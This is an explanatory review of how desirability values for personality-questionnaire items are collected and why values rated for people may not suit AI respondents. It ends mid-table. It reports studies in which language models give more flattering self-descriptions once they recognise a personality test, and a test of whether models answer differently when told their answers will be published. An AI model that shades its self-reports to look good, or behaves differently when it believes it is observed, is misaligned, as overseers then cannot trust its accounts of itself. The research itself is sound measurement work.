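# Rating how desirable questionnaire answers are for an AI respondent

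## What a desirability value is and why questionnaires need one

The desirability value of a questionnaire statement is the average of many ratings of how good or bad it is for someone to be as the statement describes. For an adult, "I pay attention to details" would get a high value and "I lose my temper over small things" a low one. Psychologists have collected these values since the early 1950s because people tend to choose answers on personality questionnaires that make them look good, and test builders who know how flattering each statement is can design the test to account for this. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but nearly all existing values measure how desirable a statement is for a person.

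### Items, traits and answer formats

A personality questionnaire is a form of self-report, which Paulhus and Vazire describe in their handbook chapter *The Self-Report Method* as by far the most common way of assessing personality. Self-report is inexpensive, it can cover hundreds of variables in one sitting, and people have seen more of their own behaviour and private thoughts than anyone else has. Its weakness is that respondents also have a stake in the result.

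Each statement in a questionnaire is an item. The respondent answers the items about itself, and may be a person, a language model speaking as itself, or a model playing a human character. Desirability values come only from raters, who judge how good or bad it would be to fit an item rather than answering it about themselves.

Questionnaire items measure traits, lasting tendencies in how someone behaves, thinks and feels. The best-known set of traits, the Big Five, consists of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (proneness to worry and stress) and openness to experience. A single item is usually an unreliable measure, so test builders write several for each trait, reverse the scores on items that describe its opposite, and average the results. For example, a conscientiousness score might include "I pay attention to details" as answered and "I leave my things lying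 about" reversed.

On a Likert item, the respondent rates how well a single statement fits, such as "I pay attention to details", often on five steps from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". A respondent can therefore give top marks to every admirable statement. Forced choice prevents this by presenting two or more statements together, such as "I pay attention to details" and "I cheer people up", and having the respondent pick the one that fits better. In the graded form, the respondent also indicates how much better it fits.

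### Flattering answers and accurate ones

Socially desirable responding means choosing an answer because it looks good rather than because it is accurate. Paulhus and Vazire give the example of a job applicant who exaggerates her credentials on one assessment because she badly wants the job. They distinguish this impression management from self-deception, in which respondents believe their own inflated descriptions. A favourable answer is not evidence of either, because it may simply be true. A careful bookkeeper who marks "very accurate" beside "I pay attention to details" is reporting a fact that reflects well on her.

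*Social desirability in personality inventories* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2013) illustrates the difference with two invented respondents who are equally extraverted. Jill Fair rates herself only on the behaviour each item describes. Jack Enhancer also shifts his rating according to how popular the description is. The two give the same answer to an item with no hint of popularity. On this account, answers are distorted only when the item is loaded and the respondent is inclined to enhance, and the test builder can change only the item.

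If everyone inflated their answers equally, the ranking of respondents would stay the same, but the averages would be wrong, which would still worry survey researchers. Paulhus and Vazire point out that the bigger problem for personality researchers is that some people inflate more than others, so a high score reflects both the trait and a habit of self-flattery.

The phrase "social desirability" has long been used to describe both questionnaire items and the people who answer them. Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, separated the two uses. They were interested in respondents' need for approval. The psychologist Allen Edwards, whom they were criticising, meant a scale value that "indicates the position of the statement on the social desirability continuum". A desirability value is a scale value of the kind Edwards described.

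### Edwards's correlation

Edwards published the founding result in 1953. One group of college students rated how desirable a set of personality traits was. A second group said whether statements describing the same traits applied to them. Across the statements, judged desirability correlated at about .87 with the share of the second group that claimed each one, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in endorsement that a straight line on desirability would account for, roughly three quarters.

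The correlation is calculated across statements, so it shows which statements students claimed most often but not whether any particular student exaggerated.

The finding has held up with newer questionnaires. In *The correlation between social desirability and endorsement rate of test items*, Pedregon (2008) randomly assigned 286 participants to four groups. One group rated how desirable the items were. The other three rated how true the items were of themselves, of their friends and family, or of people in general. Desirability ratings correlated with "true of self" ratings at .857 for items from a clinical personality inventory and at .810 for a short Big Five questionnaire.

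Bäckström and Björklund found a weaker relation using graded answers and a different index. They measured how closely each item tracked respondents' scores on two scales built to detect socially desirable responding, rather than asking raters for desirability values. Among 1,698 Swedish-speaking volunteers who answered a long Big Five inventory, items with higher average answers tracked those scales more closely, with correlations of .37 and .31. These lower figures do not contradict Edwards's because the index concerns differences among respondents.

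### Common virtues or false claims

Lönnqvist (2008) recounts in *Issues in socially desirable responding and personality research* that Edwards saw two possible explanations for his result. People might be dishonest about themselves, or they might simply have more desirable traits than undesirable ones. For example, most adults keep most of their promises, and most approve of doing so, so honest answers alone would produce a positive correlation.

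Crowne and Marlowe made this point in criticizing Edwards's 39-item scale, which was built to measure the tendency to give desirable answers. Its items came from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical test, and many of them concern symptoms. A college student who denies sleeping badly may be trying to look good, or may just sleep well. Crowne and Marlowe wrote 33 items for which the approved answer is unlikely to be true, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone." They gave both scales to 120 students, who gave the desirable answer to an average of 31.8 of 39 items on Edwards's scale but only 13.7 of 33 on the new one. Students seem much more likely to claim an approved quality when it is common. The comparison is rough, because Crowne and Marlowe did not match the two sets of items for how desirable they were.

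Some of Pedregon's results weaken the innocent explanation. If desirable traits are common and participants know it, they should credit people in general with them. Yet the correlation between desirability and "true of people in general" stayed below .45, while for friends and family it was above .80. Traub's (1961) thesis, *Social Desirability in the Rural High School*, reviews the early literature and reports a similar pattern from Edwards's later work. The correlation holds when respondents describe someone they like and turns negative when they describe someone they dislike, so approval seems to influence how people describe others. The innocent explanation remains possible, since people may like others for good qualities that those others really have, and a view of "people in general" may be little more than a stereotype.

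Only evidence from outside the questionnaire can separate the two explanations, and psychologists who looked for it reached different conclusions. According to Lönnqvist, Delroy Paulhus compared self-descriptions with ratings by people who knew the respondents well and concluded that desirable answers on his own scale departed from reality. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa similarly checked Crowne and Marlowe's scale and concluded that it mostly picked up real differences in personality. Lönnqvist's own studies of Paulhus's scales found that they measured a mixture of bias and real personality differences. Edwards's .87 therefore doesn't estimate how much people fake. A high desirability value identifies an item on which faking would benefit the respondent.

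### Edwards's pairs

Edwards's remedy did not depend on which explanation was right. If two statements are equally flattering, a wish to look good gives no reason to prefer either. He used this idea to build the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, which measures fifteen needs from the psychologist Henry Murray's theory of personality, including achievement, order, dominance and nurturance. Edwards made 210 pairs of statements about different needs with similar desirability values, and asked respondents which statement in each pair was more like them. Two statements about different traits with nearly equal desirability values form a desirability-matched pair. The reasoning has changed little since. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* describes modern forced-choice tests as assuming that respondents who struggle to find the more acceptable option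 will tend to choose the one that describes them best.

The early evidence on the inventory was mixed. Traub reports Edwards's finding that the difference in desirability remaining within a pair correlated at .40 with which statement respondents chose, so imperfect matching still let them favor the more flattering one. Traub also reviews a study of 25 nurses whose direct self-descriptions correlated at .90 with their descriptions of what is socially desirable. Their scores on Edwards's inventory correlated at only .01 with the desirable descriptions and .03 with the self-descriptions. Pairing had removed the influence of desirability, but also nearly all agreement with what the nurses said of themselves. In *A Review of the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule*, Stricker (1963) reviewed a decade of research and similarly concluded that the inventory had reduced the influence of desirability,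 but that there was little justification for assuming its scales measured the needs they were meant to measure.

A more recent objection concerns the forced-choice format itself. *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2023) reports simulations in which the two formats converged on the same information, including socially desirable responding, when there were many items and some pointed towards a trait and others away from it. Mixing items this way will often pair a flattering statement with an unflattering one, which Edwards's matching was meant to prevent. The objection is strongest against the belief that forced choice works without good desirability values.

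### Language models as respondents

Researchers began giving personality questionnaires to language models partly to describe the models and partly to use them as stand-ins for human participants. Neither use works well if models shift their answers towards what looks good. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested for this shift in models that are now several generations old, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Meta's Llama 3.

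They used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire with five-step Likert answers and varied how many items a model saw at once, from one to twenty. They presented each batch in a new session, so the model could not see items from earlier batches. A model has much more evidence that it is taking a personality test when it sees twenty items at once than when it sees only one. GPT-4's average scores changed as follows.

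| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty items at a time | Size of shift, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

All five traits moved towards the end that people prefer, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their mean.) Salecha and colleagues compared models using batches of one and ten. In this comparison, GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3 by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and the older Llama 2 by 0.18.

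Two further tests support the idea that recognising the questionnaire matters. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Even when GPT-4 saw only one question, telling it that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once. A habit of agreeing with everything explains at most part of the effect, because rewording all the items in the reverse direction reduced GPT-4's shift to 0.54 standard deviations but did not eliminate it.

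This design avoids part of the ambiguity in Edwards's correlation. The model and the items stayed the same while the batch size changed, so a stable, accurately reported trait cannot explain the difference. The experiment does not show which set of answers was more accurate. GPT-4's single-item average for extraversion was exactly the midpoint of the scale, which could reflect noncommittal answering as easily as candour. The experiment also does not reveal a motive, because Salecha and colleagues measured only answers. A model could have learned the pattern from human text without wanting anything, although Stanford HAI's news article on the study, *large language models just want to be liked*, refers to a desire to appear likable.

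Newer models still give answers near the favourable end. In the 2026 paper *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 on conscientiousness, against 3.55 for a human sample, and 2.11 on neuroticism, against 3.04. On extraversion it scored 3.10, slightly below the human 3.18. Either of Edwards's two explanations could account for these averages. A system that developers have trained to be careful and even-tempered may be overstating its good qualities, or it may be describing its behaviour fairly.

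"Favourable" in all these results means favourable for a human being. Salecha and colleagues defined the good end of each trait by what people prefer in other people. Ratings made with a human in mind are person-target ratings, and they agree well across human groups. Traub lists studies in which the values from Edwards's college sample correlated significantly with those from high school students, psychiatric patients and Norwegians. He also cites Samuel Messick's warning that group averages can agree while individuals differ widely. *Study Protocol on Intentional Distortion in Personality Assessment* has its raters read a job description before they judge any item, because desirability may depend on context even for people.

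Changing the respondent from a person to a machine is a much bigger change than moving from one job to another. Crowne and Marlowe included an item about never having intensely disliked anyone because hardly any person can truthfully agree with it. A language model that agrees may be stating a plain fact, and it is far from clear that this reflects well on the model. Finding out would require AI-target ratings, in which raters judge how good or bad it is for an AI system to fit the item. Before using any desirability value in a test for a language model, the test builder therefore has to check what kind of respondent the raters were judging.

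## How desirability values are collected from people

Researchers show a group of raters a list of items, ask how desirable each one is, and average the answers. Raters first read an instruction that specifies what kind of respondent to judge. In all the human studies described here, the respondent is a person, so the values are person-target ratings. How far an average can be relied on depends on the choices researchers make during this procedure.

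### The instruction and the scale

In a typical study, raters judge "how desirable you think each trait or characteristic is for an adult person" on a scale from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable), where 3 means undesirable, 5 neutral and 7 desirable. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) prints the full wording, which the study gave to language models. The wording comes from studies of human raters, including *Gender bias in the English language?* (Sankis, Corbitt and Widiger, 1999), which collected ratings of 1,710 trait terms.

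A characteristic's desirability value can depend on whom it is rated for. Bem (1974), in *The Measurement of Psychological Androgyny*, collected separate desirability ratings of the same characteristics "for a man" and "for a woman". She built her masculinity and femininity scales from the characteristics whose values differed between the two.

The instruction also determines whether raters give their own opinion or their view of society's. The English version of the Aachen List of Trait Words, a set of 500 adjectives, has two sets of ratings from −3 to +3. Some raters judged how positive each word was for them personally, and others judged how desirable society considers the trait. The two sets of averages ranked the words in almost the same order, but "eccentric" and "introverted" had mildly positive averages for personal opinion and negative averages for social desirability.

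Some older norms measure likeability instead of desirability. In 1968 the psychologist Norman Anderson published ratings of how likeable 555 trait words make a person, on a scale from 0 to 6. Researchers still use these ratings as desirability values. There is some justification for this, as Bellezza (1986) notes that ratings of pleasantness, goodness, desirability and likeability correlate highly, and cites correlations of .95 and .96 from earlier studies.

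### Raters, order and averaging

Researchers must decide who the raters should be and how many they need. The raters can be experts in personality testing or people like those who will take the test. Hommel (2023), in *Expanding the methodological toolbox*, reports that the literature has no consistent guidelines on either question. Hommel gathered published ratings from 14 studies to train a language model to predict them. Those studies used between 18 and 581 raters each.

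Long lists tire people, so researchers often split them. In *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language*, Leistner, Hommel and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 876 German descriptors on six properties, including social desirability. Each participant rated about 175 descriptors on a single property, from 0 to 100, and was paid €10. To catch people clicking without reading, the researchers mixed in invented words, whose correct response was "can't answer". They excluded 153 participants, about a quarter, for failing this check or for using "can't answer" too often on real words. They concede that some of those people may have been honestly unsure.

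Raters usually see the items in random order. A mildly rude item may look better after several cruel ones, and raters pay less attention near the end of a long list. Giving each rater a different order spreads these effects across all the items.

The desirability value is then the mean. If *n* raters judge an item and rater *i* gives it the rating *xᵢ*, the value is

d = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Researchers check the averages by estimating their reliability, which is roughly the share of the variation among them that reflects differences between items rather than who happened to do the rating. Leistner and colleagues obtained a reliability of .98 for desirability, with about 15 raters per trait descriptor. From that, the standard formula gives a reliability of roughly .76 for a single rater. Raters agreed far less about the other five properties, with reliabilities of .57 for how abstract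 a descriptor is and between .73 and .79 for the remaining four.

### The main norm sets

A published table of desirability values is called a norm set. Most large norm sets cover single adjectives. Values for full questionnaire items are harder to find, but test builders need them because "I pay attention to details" may have a different value from "careful".

| Norm set | What the raters judged | Raters per item |
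|---|---|---|
| Anderson, 1968 | 555 English trait words | 100 |
| Hampson, Goldberg and John, 1987 | 573 English person-descriptive terms | 45 |
| Aachen list, English version | 500 English trait words | about 200 |
| Hughes and colleagues, 2021 | 435 items from four Big Five questionnaires | 42 or 43 |
| Leistner and colleagues, 2025 | 876 German descriptors | about 15 |

The only full questionnaire items in the table come from Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues (2021), *Spotting the “Ideal” Personality Response*, a study of forced-choice tests for job applicants. By Hommel's count, their ratings cover 239 items from a long public-domain inventory, 98 from the Big Five Aspects Scale, 60 from the Big Five Inventory-2 and 38 from a set of Big Five markers. Other studies of full items have used more people. Hommel mentions one that recruited and trained 157 judges to rate 1,470 personality statements,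 and lists another in which 193 people rated 43 of the 44 items in a Big Five questionnaire.

Desirability values for people seem stable over time and similar between English-speaking countries. Hampson, Goldberg and John (1987) had 45 British adults rate their terms and compared the results with American values where these existed. The two sets correlated substantially, and the desirability values were stable over a 20-year interval. Chandler (2018), in *Likeableness and meaningfulness ratings of 555 (+487) person-descriptive words*, collected new ratings of Anderson's words half a century later and found a high correlation with the original ratings.

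Chandler also found significant differences in likability for a large proportion of the words. The two findings are compatible because a correlation across hundreds of words depends mainly on the distance between words like "sincere" and words like "cruel", so one word's rating can shift by half a point with little effect. A shift of that size hardly matters for describing what people value. It matters more to a test builder who wants two statements to be equally flattering, especially if only one of them has shifted.

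### How precise an average is

The standard error of a desirability value measures how much the average would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new raters from the same population. It is

standard error = s / √n

where *s* is the standard deviation of the raters' answers to that item and *n* is the number of raters. Suppose the ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1.8 on the nine-point scale. With 42 raters, the standard error is 1.8 / 6.48, or 0.28. With 200 raters it is 1.8 / 14.14, or 0.13. Halving the error takes four times as many raters.

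To call two items equally desirable, a test builder needs to know the difference between their values, which includes the error in both. If the ratings of the two items are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one item. The last column below gives the resulting 95% margin.

| Raters | Standard error of one value | 95% margin on the gap between two values |
|---|---|---|
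| 15 | 0.46 | ±1.29 |
| 42 | 0.28 | ±0.77 |
| 100 | 0.18 | ±0.50 |
| 200 | 0.13 | ±0.35 |
| 400 | 0.09 | ±0.25 |

Two items with similar average ratings may still differ in desirability. If 42 raters give one item an average of 6.0 and another 6.1, the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.67 in favour of the first to 0.87 in favour of the second. A statistical test would find no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the items are equal, because a study this small would miss many real differences. It is better to decide beforehand how large a gap is tolerable and then check that the whole range of plausible gaps falls within that limit. Even if the two averages were identical, this check would require about 100 raters for a tolerance of half a point and about 400 for a quarter of a point.

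Searching for pairs adds to the problem because a pool of 100 items contains 4,950 possible pairs, and those with the smallest observed gaps will include many in which rating errors happened to offset a real difference.

These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that ratings of the two items are uncorrelated. Usually the same people rate both items, and someone who rates everything highly raises both averages without changing the gap between them. With a correlation of .3 between the ratings, the margin for 42 raters shrinks from 0.77 to 0.64. If people who rate one item high tend to rate the other low, the margin grows, reaching 0.88 for a correlation of −.3.

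The second assumption is the standard deviation of 1.8, which in practice varies a great deal between items. Anderson's list gives the variance (the square of the standard deviation) for every word. According to the copy in Wright (1998), *555 Anderson personality trait words*, ratings of "sincere" had a variance of 0.30 and ratings of "discriminating" had a variance of 3.48. With 100 raters each, their standard errors are about 0.05 and 0.19 on Anderson's scale. On a nine-point scale, the standard deviations would be about 0.7 and 2.5. A figure of 1.8 therefore suits an item that people disagree about, and most of Anderson's words would need fewer raters than the table suggests.

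Desirability values can have a high reliability and still be too imprecise for matching traits. If the values in a pool have a standard deviation of 2 points, a reliability of .98 still leaves a standard error of 2 × √0.02, or about 0.28 points. Fifteen raters may be enough to separate good traits from bad ones but too few to find two that are equally good.

Adding raters also cannot correct for sampling the wrong population. The standard error reflects only random variation in sampling from one population, so four hundred students would give a very precise estimate of what students think, but not necessarily of what other people think.

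### When raters disagree

In Anderson's list, "discriminating" and "emotional" have the same average rating, 2.83. But the ratings for "discriminating" have about three times the variance of those for "emotional", which is 1.23. Some raters may have read "discriminating" as having good taste and others as being prejudiced. A test builder who looked only at the averages would consider the two words matched.

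Pavlov, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Item desirability matching in forced-choice test construction*, object to the standard practice of matching items by the absolute difference between their average desirability ratings. This measure makes sense if each item has one true desirability value and raters differ from it only by error, but there may be no such value if people really hold different views of an item. Pavlov and colleagues propose measuring how closely each rater's judgements of the two items agree.

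Six invented raters show the difference. All three items below have an average of exactly 6.

| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Rater 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: I plan my day in advance | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B: I take risks | 9 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| C: I enjoy quiet conversations | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

By the usual measure, A matches B and C equally well, since both gaps are zero. But every rater sees a difference of 2 or 3 points between A and B. Raters 1, 3 and 5 think risk-taking is clearly better, and the other three think planning is. No rater sees a difference of more than 1 point between A and C.

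An agreement index, such as the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, turns this into a number. The coefficient can be calculated here as 1 minus the ratio of the average gap within raters to the gap expected if both ratings were random. On a nine-point scale, the random gap is 2.96. For A and C, the average gap is 0.33, so the index is 1 − 0.33 / 2.96, or .89. For A and B, the average gap is 2.67 and the index is only .10, close to what random ratings would produce.

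If six people with these opinions took a test and tried to look good, three would choose A and three would choose B, so the group average would hardly move. The best defence of the usual method is that opposite errors may cancel in this way when a researcher compares large groups. But if an employer were comparing two applicants, each applicant's choice would reflect what that person thinks employers admire. Using real ratings, Pavlov and colleagues found that relying on averages can pair items with relatively poor agreement.

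Raters rarely disagree much about the extremes. In Anderson's list, "liar" has a variance of 0.36, about as low as "sincere". Disagreement is more common in the middle of the scale, where an average can combine high and low ratings. Leistner and colleagues found that desirability values form two clusters, one of good descriptors and one of bad, with few in between. A test builder who wants neutral statements therefore has few to choose from, and these include many of the most disputed items.

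Agreement indices also require more data. To compare two items, they need ratings of both from the same people, so they can't be calculated from a published table of averages. When each rater judges only part of a long list, as in the German study, many pairs of items have few or no raters in common.

### Desirable for which job

The phrase "for an adult person" doesn't specify a setting, so raters have to imagine one. The setting matters because being talkative can be desirable at a party but annoying in a library. A desirability value collected this way may therefore be wrong for a test that people take for a particular purpose.

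Job applications provide the clearest evidence. Hughes and colleagues asked 436 respondents how the "ideal" applicant would answer forced-choice blocks, which are groups of statements presented together. They varied the job and how closely the statements matched in desirability. If the statements in a block are equally desirable, people should not agree on which answer is best. Respondents agreed only slightly when the matching was closest, and noticeably more as it got worse. But the ideal answers still differed between jobs, even in closely matched blocks, so a block balanced for one job can favour a particular answer for another.

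The setting also affects how much people distort their answers. In *People “fake-good” on personality self-reports more strongly in a job context*, Rau, Schömann and Grosz (2025) had 231 participants complete the Big Five Inventory-2 honestly and then again with instructions to fake good. Participants faked more strongly when they imagined applying for a job than when they imagined dating. Perhaps people have a clearer idea of what employers want than of what a date wants, though the size of the shift alone cannot establish that.

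Test builders can collect ratings for the setting in which the test will be used by telling raters which job to have in mind. This works for an employer who hires hundreds of people for the same position. A general-purpose questionnaire would need a new rating study for every use, which is expensive. General values are still a reasonable starting point for such a questionnaire, provided the test builder checks the items most likely to depend on the setting.

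### When the strongest answer is not the best

A single value per item also implies that if a trait is good, more of it is better. Kuncel and Tellegen (2009) tested this by having raters judge how desirable it is to endorse an item to different degrees, such as "agree" or "strongly agree". The relation between endorsement and desirability was often curved, and its shape varied too much across items for any general rule to describe them all. The shape could also differ between a work setting and life in general.

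In a second study, Kuncel and Tellegen told people to present themselves as favourably as possible. For some attributes, people chose "agree" over "strongly agree". They explained that the stronger answer suggested bad behaviour, or that others might react badly to it. For example, someone who strongly agrees that she pays attention to details might seem unable to finish her work.

Later evidence suggests that the effect is real but usually mild. In *Not too little, but not too much*, participants rated hypothetical applicants for one of four jobs based on the option each applicant had chosen on a five-point item. The most extreme favourable option generally got the highest rating, but ratings levelled off just before it, so moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" added little. For some items, the pattern depended on the job. On this evidence, assuming that desirability rises with the trait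 gets the direction right for most items but overstates the reward for an extreme answer.

Kleinbub and Seitz (2026) point out in *When perceptions of social desirability differ* that most of the recent statistical models of faking still make the simpler assumption that a respondent who fakes more is always more likely to choose a higher response category. Such a model would give wrong results for a careful faker who chooses "agree" rather than the highest category.

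The problem affects Likert items most directly. Plain forced choice has no extreme option to avoid, but graded forced choice has part of the same problem. Someone who thinks "much more like me" sounds boastful or rigid can choose "slightly more like me" instead, even if the two statements have equal desirability values.

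## Which items can be put to an AI at all

A desirability rating makes sense only if the item could describe the respondent. Raters can say how desirable it is for an adult to be the life of the party, but language models do not go to parties, so anyone rating that item for an AI assistant first has to decide what it could mean. Researchers have removed or reworded items written for humans, or written new ones, mostly using their own judgement and without collecting ratings of how desirable each item is for an AI.

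### Where human items fail

*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) gives "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around" as examples of established questionnaire items that do not apply to language models. A model that disagrees with the second scores higher on conscientiousness, although it has no belongings to leave around. Its answer is literally true but is not evidence of how carefully it works.

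Raters would have a similar problem. One might take "belongings" to mean temporary files left in a shared folder and rate the item undesirable. Another might choose the neutral midpoint because the situation cannot arise. Their average would combine judgements of two different statements, as the average for "discriminating" in Anderson's list probably does. A rating study could reduce this problem by letting raters mark an item as inapplicable, much as Leistner and colleagues offered "can't answer" for words that raters did not understand.

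Whether an item applies also depends on the role the model is playing. The question about parties is difficult to apply when a model answers as itself, but it makes sense if a researcher tells the model to answer as a 40-year-old accountant from Leeds. In that case, person-target ratings are the right ones to use.

Models sometimes refuse to answer such items, and Zierahn and colleagues cite three studies that found frequent refusals. But a model may answer only because it was told to pick a number, so an answer is not evidence that the item applies.

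### Removing the items that do not apply

The simplest remedy is to delete the items that make no sense for an AI. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) removed 17 of the 33 items in Crowne and Marlowe's scale. These were statements about emotions, thoughts or real-world interactions, which the researchers considered inapplicable to language models.

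Malberg and colleagues used the remaining statements to test whether models answer differently in public. Each model rated how true a statement was of itself on a seven-point scale. They told the model either that its answer would stay confidential or that it would be published and could be linked back to the model. A model showed social desirability bias if it reported undesirable behaviour in the confidential version but desirable behaviour in the public one. They tested 20 models for 30 biases, including this one, and found evidence of every bias in at least some models.

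This process removed more than half of a standard scale, and other researchers might have removed different items. For example, people disagree about whether a language model has thoughts. Answers to the remaining items may also be more or less desirable for an AI than for a person, but Malberg and colleagues did not change which answers counted as desirable.

The approved answers may also be true of a model when they are rarely true of people. For example, a model that concedes errors as soon as a user points them out might accurately agree with the item "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Unlike simply counting desirable answers, comparing confidential and public answers avoids part of this problem, because the statement is equally true or false in both versions.

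### Rewording the items

Deleting items leaves gaps in what a questionnaire covers, so some researchers have reworded items instead. *LMLPA* (2024), short for Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment, adapts a Big Five questionnaire to what language models can do. Tosato and colleagues introduced another adapted version, the BFI-LLM, in 2025.

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared such adaptations with the human originals by evaluating the content validity of five Big Five inventories, meaning how well the items suit what each inventory is supposed to measure in a language model. According to *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026), two widely used human inventories, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 120-item IPIP-NEO, had insufficient content validity for language models, while the BFI-LLM and LMLPA had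 high content validity.

Better items still did not produce the expected traits. In human data, answers to items about the same Big Five trait tend to rise and fall together, which is the main reason for treating the trait as one thing. Zierahn and colleagues analysed answers from 244 models in 49 families and did not recover the five groups, even with the adapted inventories. Differences between models accounted for only about 3% of the variance in scores, so the inventories barely distinguished between models.

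Dregger and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check separately whether an item describes something a machine can do and whether the trait it belongs to exists in machines. Collecting desirability ratings requires only the first, because a rater can judge how good it is for an AI to check its work without assuming that AI systems have a trait of conscientiousness. Using desirability-matched pairs requires both. If the supposed traits are not coherent in language models, researchers cannot add up a model's choices between the statements into trait scores, however well the desirability values match.

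Dregger and colleagues found similar problems when people described chatbots. They ran three experiments with 395 participants in total, and in the third they used both a short human Big Five inventory and a questionnaire written for machines. The human inventory was unreliable, and participants considered its items less suitable. Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over to chatbots, but extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension. These results concern how users see a chatbot, so they do not show how a model would describe itself.

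### Writing items for language models

A third approach is to start from what language models do. The largest set of AI-directed items so far appears to be the one that Contreras (2026) describes in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*. Contreras searched research on AI safety and evaluation for behaviours that vary between models, and grouped them into 12 dimensions:

- agreeing with users or objecting
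- following instructions or using judgement
- confidence
- refusing requests
- verbosity
- hedging
- creativity
- dwelling on risks
- apologising
- taking initiative
- warmth
- self-disclosure

For each dimension, Contreras wrote 20 Likert items and five scenarios with four possible responses, making 300 items in all. About half of the Likert items describe the opposite of their dimension. One verbosity item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Most items assume a model answering a user in a chat, and would be harder to apply to one working alone on a long task.

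Contreras followed six rules in writing the Likert items.

| Rule | Example or reason |
|---|---|
| Describe behaviour and not inner states | "I tend to" instead of "I feel" |
| Avoid words that imply human experience | "I believe" instead of "comfortable" or "enjoy" |
| Avoid absolutes | "Always" and "never" produce uniform answers |
| Avoid self-deprecation | Models uniformly deny doing things "unnecessarily" |
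| Make no comparisons with other models | Comparisons would measure self-concept instead of behaviour |
| Soften the wording where possible | "May not" instead of "probably don't", to reduce pressure to look good |

The rules about inner states and human experience help keep the items applicable to an AI. The rules about self-deprecation and softening address desirability. If every model denies refusing requests unnecessarily, an item about unnecessary refusals cannot distinguish cautious models from permissive ones. To avoid this, Contreras described a difference in threshold, as in "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable."

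The rewording makes the item easier to agree with, but it also changes the meaning. Refusing needlessly is a fault, but a model that declines what others accept may just have high standards, and some raters might even read that description as a compliment. The item could have moved from undesirable to neutral or even desirable, and only ratings could show how far.

Contreras reports no desirability ratings, from people or from models. After drafting the items, Contreras reviewed them against the rules, cut redundant ones and asked several leading models for informal comments. The study included no controlled comparison of different wordings, so it cannot show whether softening the wording reduced the pressure to look good. Some items in the final questionnaire seem to break the rules. One begins "I am comfortable saying", although Contreras set out to avoid the word "comfortable". Another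 reads "I sometimes soften negative feedback to the point where the core message is lost", so a respondent who agrees with it is plainly admitting a fault.

### How 25 models answered

In March 2026, Contreras gave the items to 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Showing one item at a time should limit the shift towards flattering answers that Salecha and colleagues observed with larger batches of items.

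No model refused more than 0.1% of the time, even though Contreras also gave the models the 44-item Big Five Inventory, one of the two human inventories with insufficient content validity. Contreras cites an earlier study in which major models refused about 30% of the time on standard human scales. The newer models may be more compliant, or they may have refused less because the prompt told them to respond only with a number.

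Contreras then used factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, on the 240 Likert items from the first 15 runs. It produced five groups, or factors, containing 100 of the items, which Contreras named Responsiveness, Deference, Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity. None of the factors correlated significantly with a Big Five trait, though with only 25 models, the test could detect only very strong correlations.

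The factors were nearly identical in the other 15 runs, with a similarity of at least .957 on an index where 1 is a perfect match. As Contreras acknowledges, both sets of runs came from the same models, so other models might not produce the same five factors. Choosing five was also partly a matter of judgement, since the preregistered rule suggested 19 factors, many of them small and hard to interpret. The five-factor model scored .528 on a standard index of fit, well below the minimum of .90 that Contreras had set beforehand.

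### Self-descriptions and behaviour

If a model's answers describe it accurately, they should match what observers see. To test this, Contreras sent each model 20 ordinary user messages, four aimed at each factor. One is a question about the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, and another comes from someone who plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner. Each model responded five times to each message, for a total of 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them, and three language models rated all of them except those from their own developers' models.

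The table shows each factor's range of scores on the five-point scale, followed by correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | What a high score is meant to show | Range of model scores | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 1.49–3.79 | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Stays in scope and withholds judgement | 1.01–1.98 | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
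| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | 2.77–4.67 | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
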